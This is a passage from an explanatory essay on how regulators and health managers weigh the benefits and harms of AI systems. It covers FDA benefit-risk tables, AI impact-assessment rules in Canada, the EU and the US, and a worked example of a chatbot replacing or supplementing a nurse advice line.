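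The guidance also deals with conflicts between individuals and the group. Some patients may want a risky drug that would do more harm than good across everyone likely to take it. The FDA could approve it only if reviewers could identify in advance the patients who benefit most, and then only for those patients. The same approach might suit an AI companion that helped housebound people but harmed teenagers.

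The FDA began work on the table in 2009, after drug companies, patients and others had pressed it to explain its decisions more clearly. According to the agency's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), completed tables for approved drugs are public. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reports that the FDA values quantitative analysis alongside qualitative methods but is sceptical of weighting everything numerically, because this involves subjective assumptions.

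Angelis and Phillips answer that regulators make subjective judgements either way, and that people can hold only a handful of facts in mind at once. Their first point is correct, but it doesn't mean a number is always better. A written verdict can include a consideration that nobody knows how to score, and it avoids the risk that someone will treat a score of 42 as meaningfully better than 40. But readers can learn from it why the FDA approved a drug without learning how much worse the side effects would have had to be for the FDA to refuse. It is also harder to notice if reviewers treat the same side effect as decisive for one drug and minor for another.

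Numbers and judgement can be combined. Angelis and Phillips would use words alone when a drug has one or two benefits and only minor side effects. With more effects, they would add a table of the main results, and with more than about six to ten, or when assessors disagree, they would score everything. The full process took four to six experts about six hours for each of several drugs, which is little work for an important decision. Psychologists who assess offenders instead work through a fixed list of proven risk factors and then form their own view, an approach known as structured professional judgement. Its advocates claim that it is as accurate as a formula and more useful for managing risk, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

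### What AI rules ask for

Some governments now require a written assessment before officials use certain AI systems. Canada's is the most numerical. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a government benefit. Their answers to a questionnaire are scored, and the score places the system at one of four levels of impact, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Departments also explain why they want to automate, but a large benefit doesn't cancel a risk in the score, so the assessment determines which safeguards a system needs without testing whether it would do more good than harm.

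The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. They must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. This part of the Act doesn't require them to weigh those harms against benefits. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several of the Act's duties on high-risk systems. It adds that the Act will work only if authorities have enough capacity and the technical standards are finished.

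The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but in April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must describe the expected benefits and costs as well as the possible harms. This comes closer to a judgement of net benefit, but the instructions contain no method for weighing the benefits against the costs and harms.

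Older voluntary guidance has a similar gap. Jenkins and Nericcio found in 2023 that the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped organizations identify AI's risks but offered no concrete measure of AI's effects on people.

A completed assessment form doesn't show that anybody is better off. Prabhakar and colleagues compare what AI policies in seven countries and the EU provide on paper, and they don't treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance or social benefit. Researchers could find out whether assessments work by counting how often officials changed or abandoned a system because of one, then checking whether the people affected did better as a result.

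A list of risks, like a count of incidents, leaves out what would happen without the AI. It may record that an AI service would miss 60 medical emergencies a year but not that the nurses who now do the job miss 80.

### A worked example: AI health advice

Imagine a regional health service whose nurses advise 100,000 people a year by phone on whether to rest at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. A company offers a chatbot that gives the same kind of advice without the wait. The figures in this example are invented, except for the £13,000 value of a wellbeing-year (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year).

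The managers first decide which options to compare: keeping the nurses, replacing them with the chatbot, or offering the chatbot first and a nurse to anyone who asks. They don't compare the chatbot with no advice at all, which would make it look excellent, because nobody is proposing to stop giving advice. Some callers already consult a general-purpose chatbot at home. The managers let them continue in every trial, because they would also do so without the new service.

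The managers next apply the floors. After consulting patients, they decide that no group may have more than 4% of its emergencies missed, which is the share nurses miss now. Staff test the chatbot on the records of 10,000 past emergencies, and it misses 3%. But 200 of those patients had limited English, and the chatbot misses 18 of their emergencies, or 9%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since the true rate for this group is probably between 6% and 14%. Replacing the nurses would therefore breach the floor, however much time it saved everyone else. The combined service passes if it sends these patients straight to a nurse. The managers can decide this step from the numbers because people have already agreed on the limit and the test shows whether the chatbot meets it.

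The managers then estimate that the combined service would miss 20 fewer emergencies a year than nurses alone. About 2,000 of the 100,000 callers have an emergency, and the combined service would miss 3% of them instead of 4%. The two services cost the same to run.

| Effect over a year | Calculation | Wellbeing-years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed emergencies | 20 people × 10 each | +200 |
| Quicker reassurance | 100,000 people × 0.1 points × 2 days | +55 |
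| More needless hospital visits | 1,500 visits × £200 ÷ £13,000 | −23 |
| Anxiety from constant checking | 500 people × 0.4 points × 1 year | −200 |
| Total | | +32 |

The total of +32 is too uncertain to help the managers much in deciding whether to go ahead. The figure of 500 anxious people comes from a small pilot, and the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500, so the total could be as high as +192 or as low as −368. Uncertainty about missed emergencies matters less, since the test on past records suggests a reduction of between 10 and 30, which moves the total by 100 in either direction. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows the managers that they need a better estimate of the number of anxious people.

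The managers interview 40 people from the pilot, deliberately including some who used the chatbot every day. Several say they asked about the same symptom night after night, because each answer calmed them for an hour or so. A nurse would have noticed this pattern by the fourth call. The managers change the service so that a nurse phones anyone who asks about the same symptom three times. In a second, larger pilot, the estimated number of anxious people falls to 150, so their loss is now 60 wellbeing-years and the total is +172. The managers needed the interviews to find the cause and the second pilot to check that the change had worked.

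In the interviews, some people said they had told the chatbot about symptoms they had been too embarrassed to mention to a nurse. The table doesn't list this separately, but if it helps to catch emergencies, the first row already includes part of the benefit, and adding it again would count that part twice. Several older people said they felt that the health service no longer wanted to talk to them. No row of the table includes this, so the managers record it in words beside the total.

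They then vary the weights.

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| Original weights | +172 |
| A missed emergency costs 5 wellbeing-years instead of 10 | +72 |
| Losses to anxious people count three times as much | +52 |
| Both changes together | −48 |

The combined service is still the better option if only one assumption changes, but not if both do. Someone who gives strong priority to anxious people and thinks most missed emergencies turn out all right could reasonably vote against it. The managers can investigate how missed emergencies turn out, but how much priority anxious people deserve is a moral question.

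Finally, they write down their decision. They will run the combined service for a year, because it meets the floor and does better than nurses alone under most of the assumptions they consider reasonable. They name the two members who disagreed and give their reasons. They also list what would change their minds:

- the service misses more than 4% of emergencies in any group of patients
- more than 580 people become seriously anxious, which would cancel the benefit at the original weights
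- free chatbots improve so much that the service no longer adds anything

The managers will also keep counting needless hospital visits, because a company judged only on missed emergencies could improve its score by sending everyone to hospital. Nurses may overrule the chatbot, but they must record each case so that the managers can see how often the nurses were right.

Suppose that a year later the company has a better chatbot, which misses only 2.5% of emergencies in every group. Closing the nurse line would no longer breach any floor, and would free £2 million a year for other treatment. Some managers believe that a frightened person should always be able to speak to a human. Others think this is a luxury that takes money from the treatment of patients on waiting lists. A survey could show how many callers want a nurse, and the accounts show that keeping the line open costs £20 a caller.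 The managers could agree on both figures and still vote differently. They would have to debate the decision, preferably after hearing from patients on both sides, and then publish their reasons under their own names.
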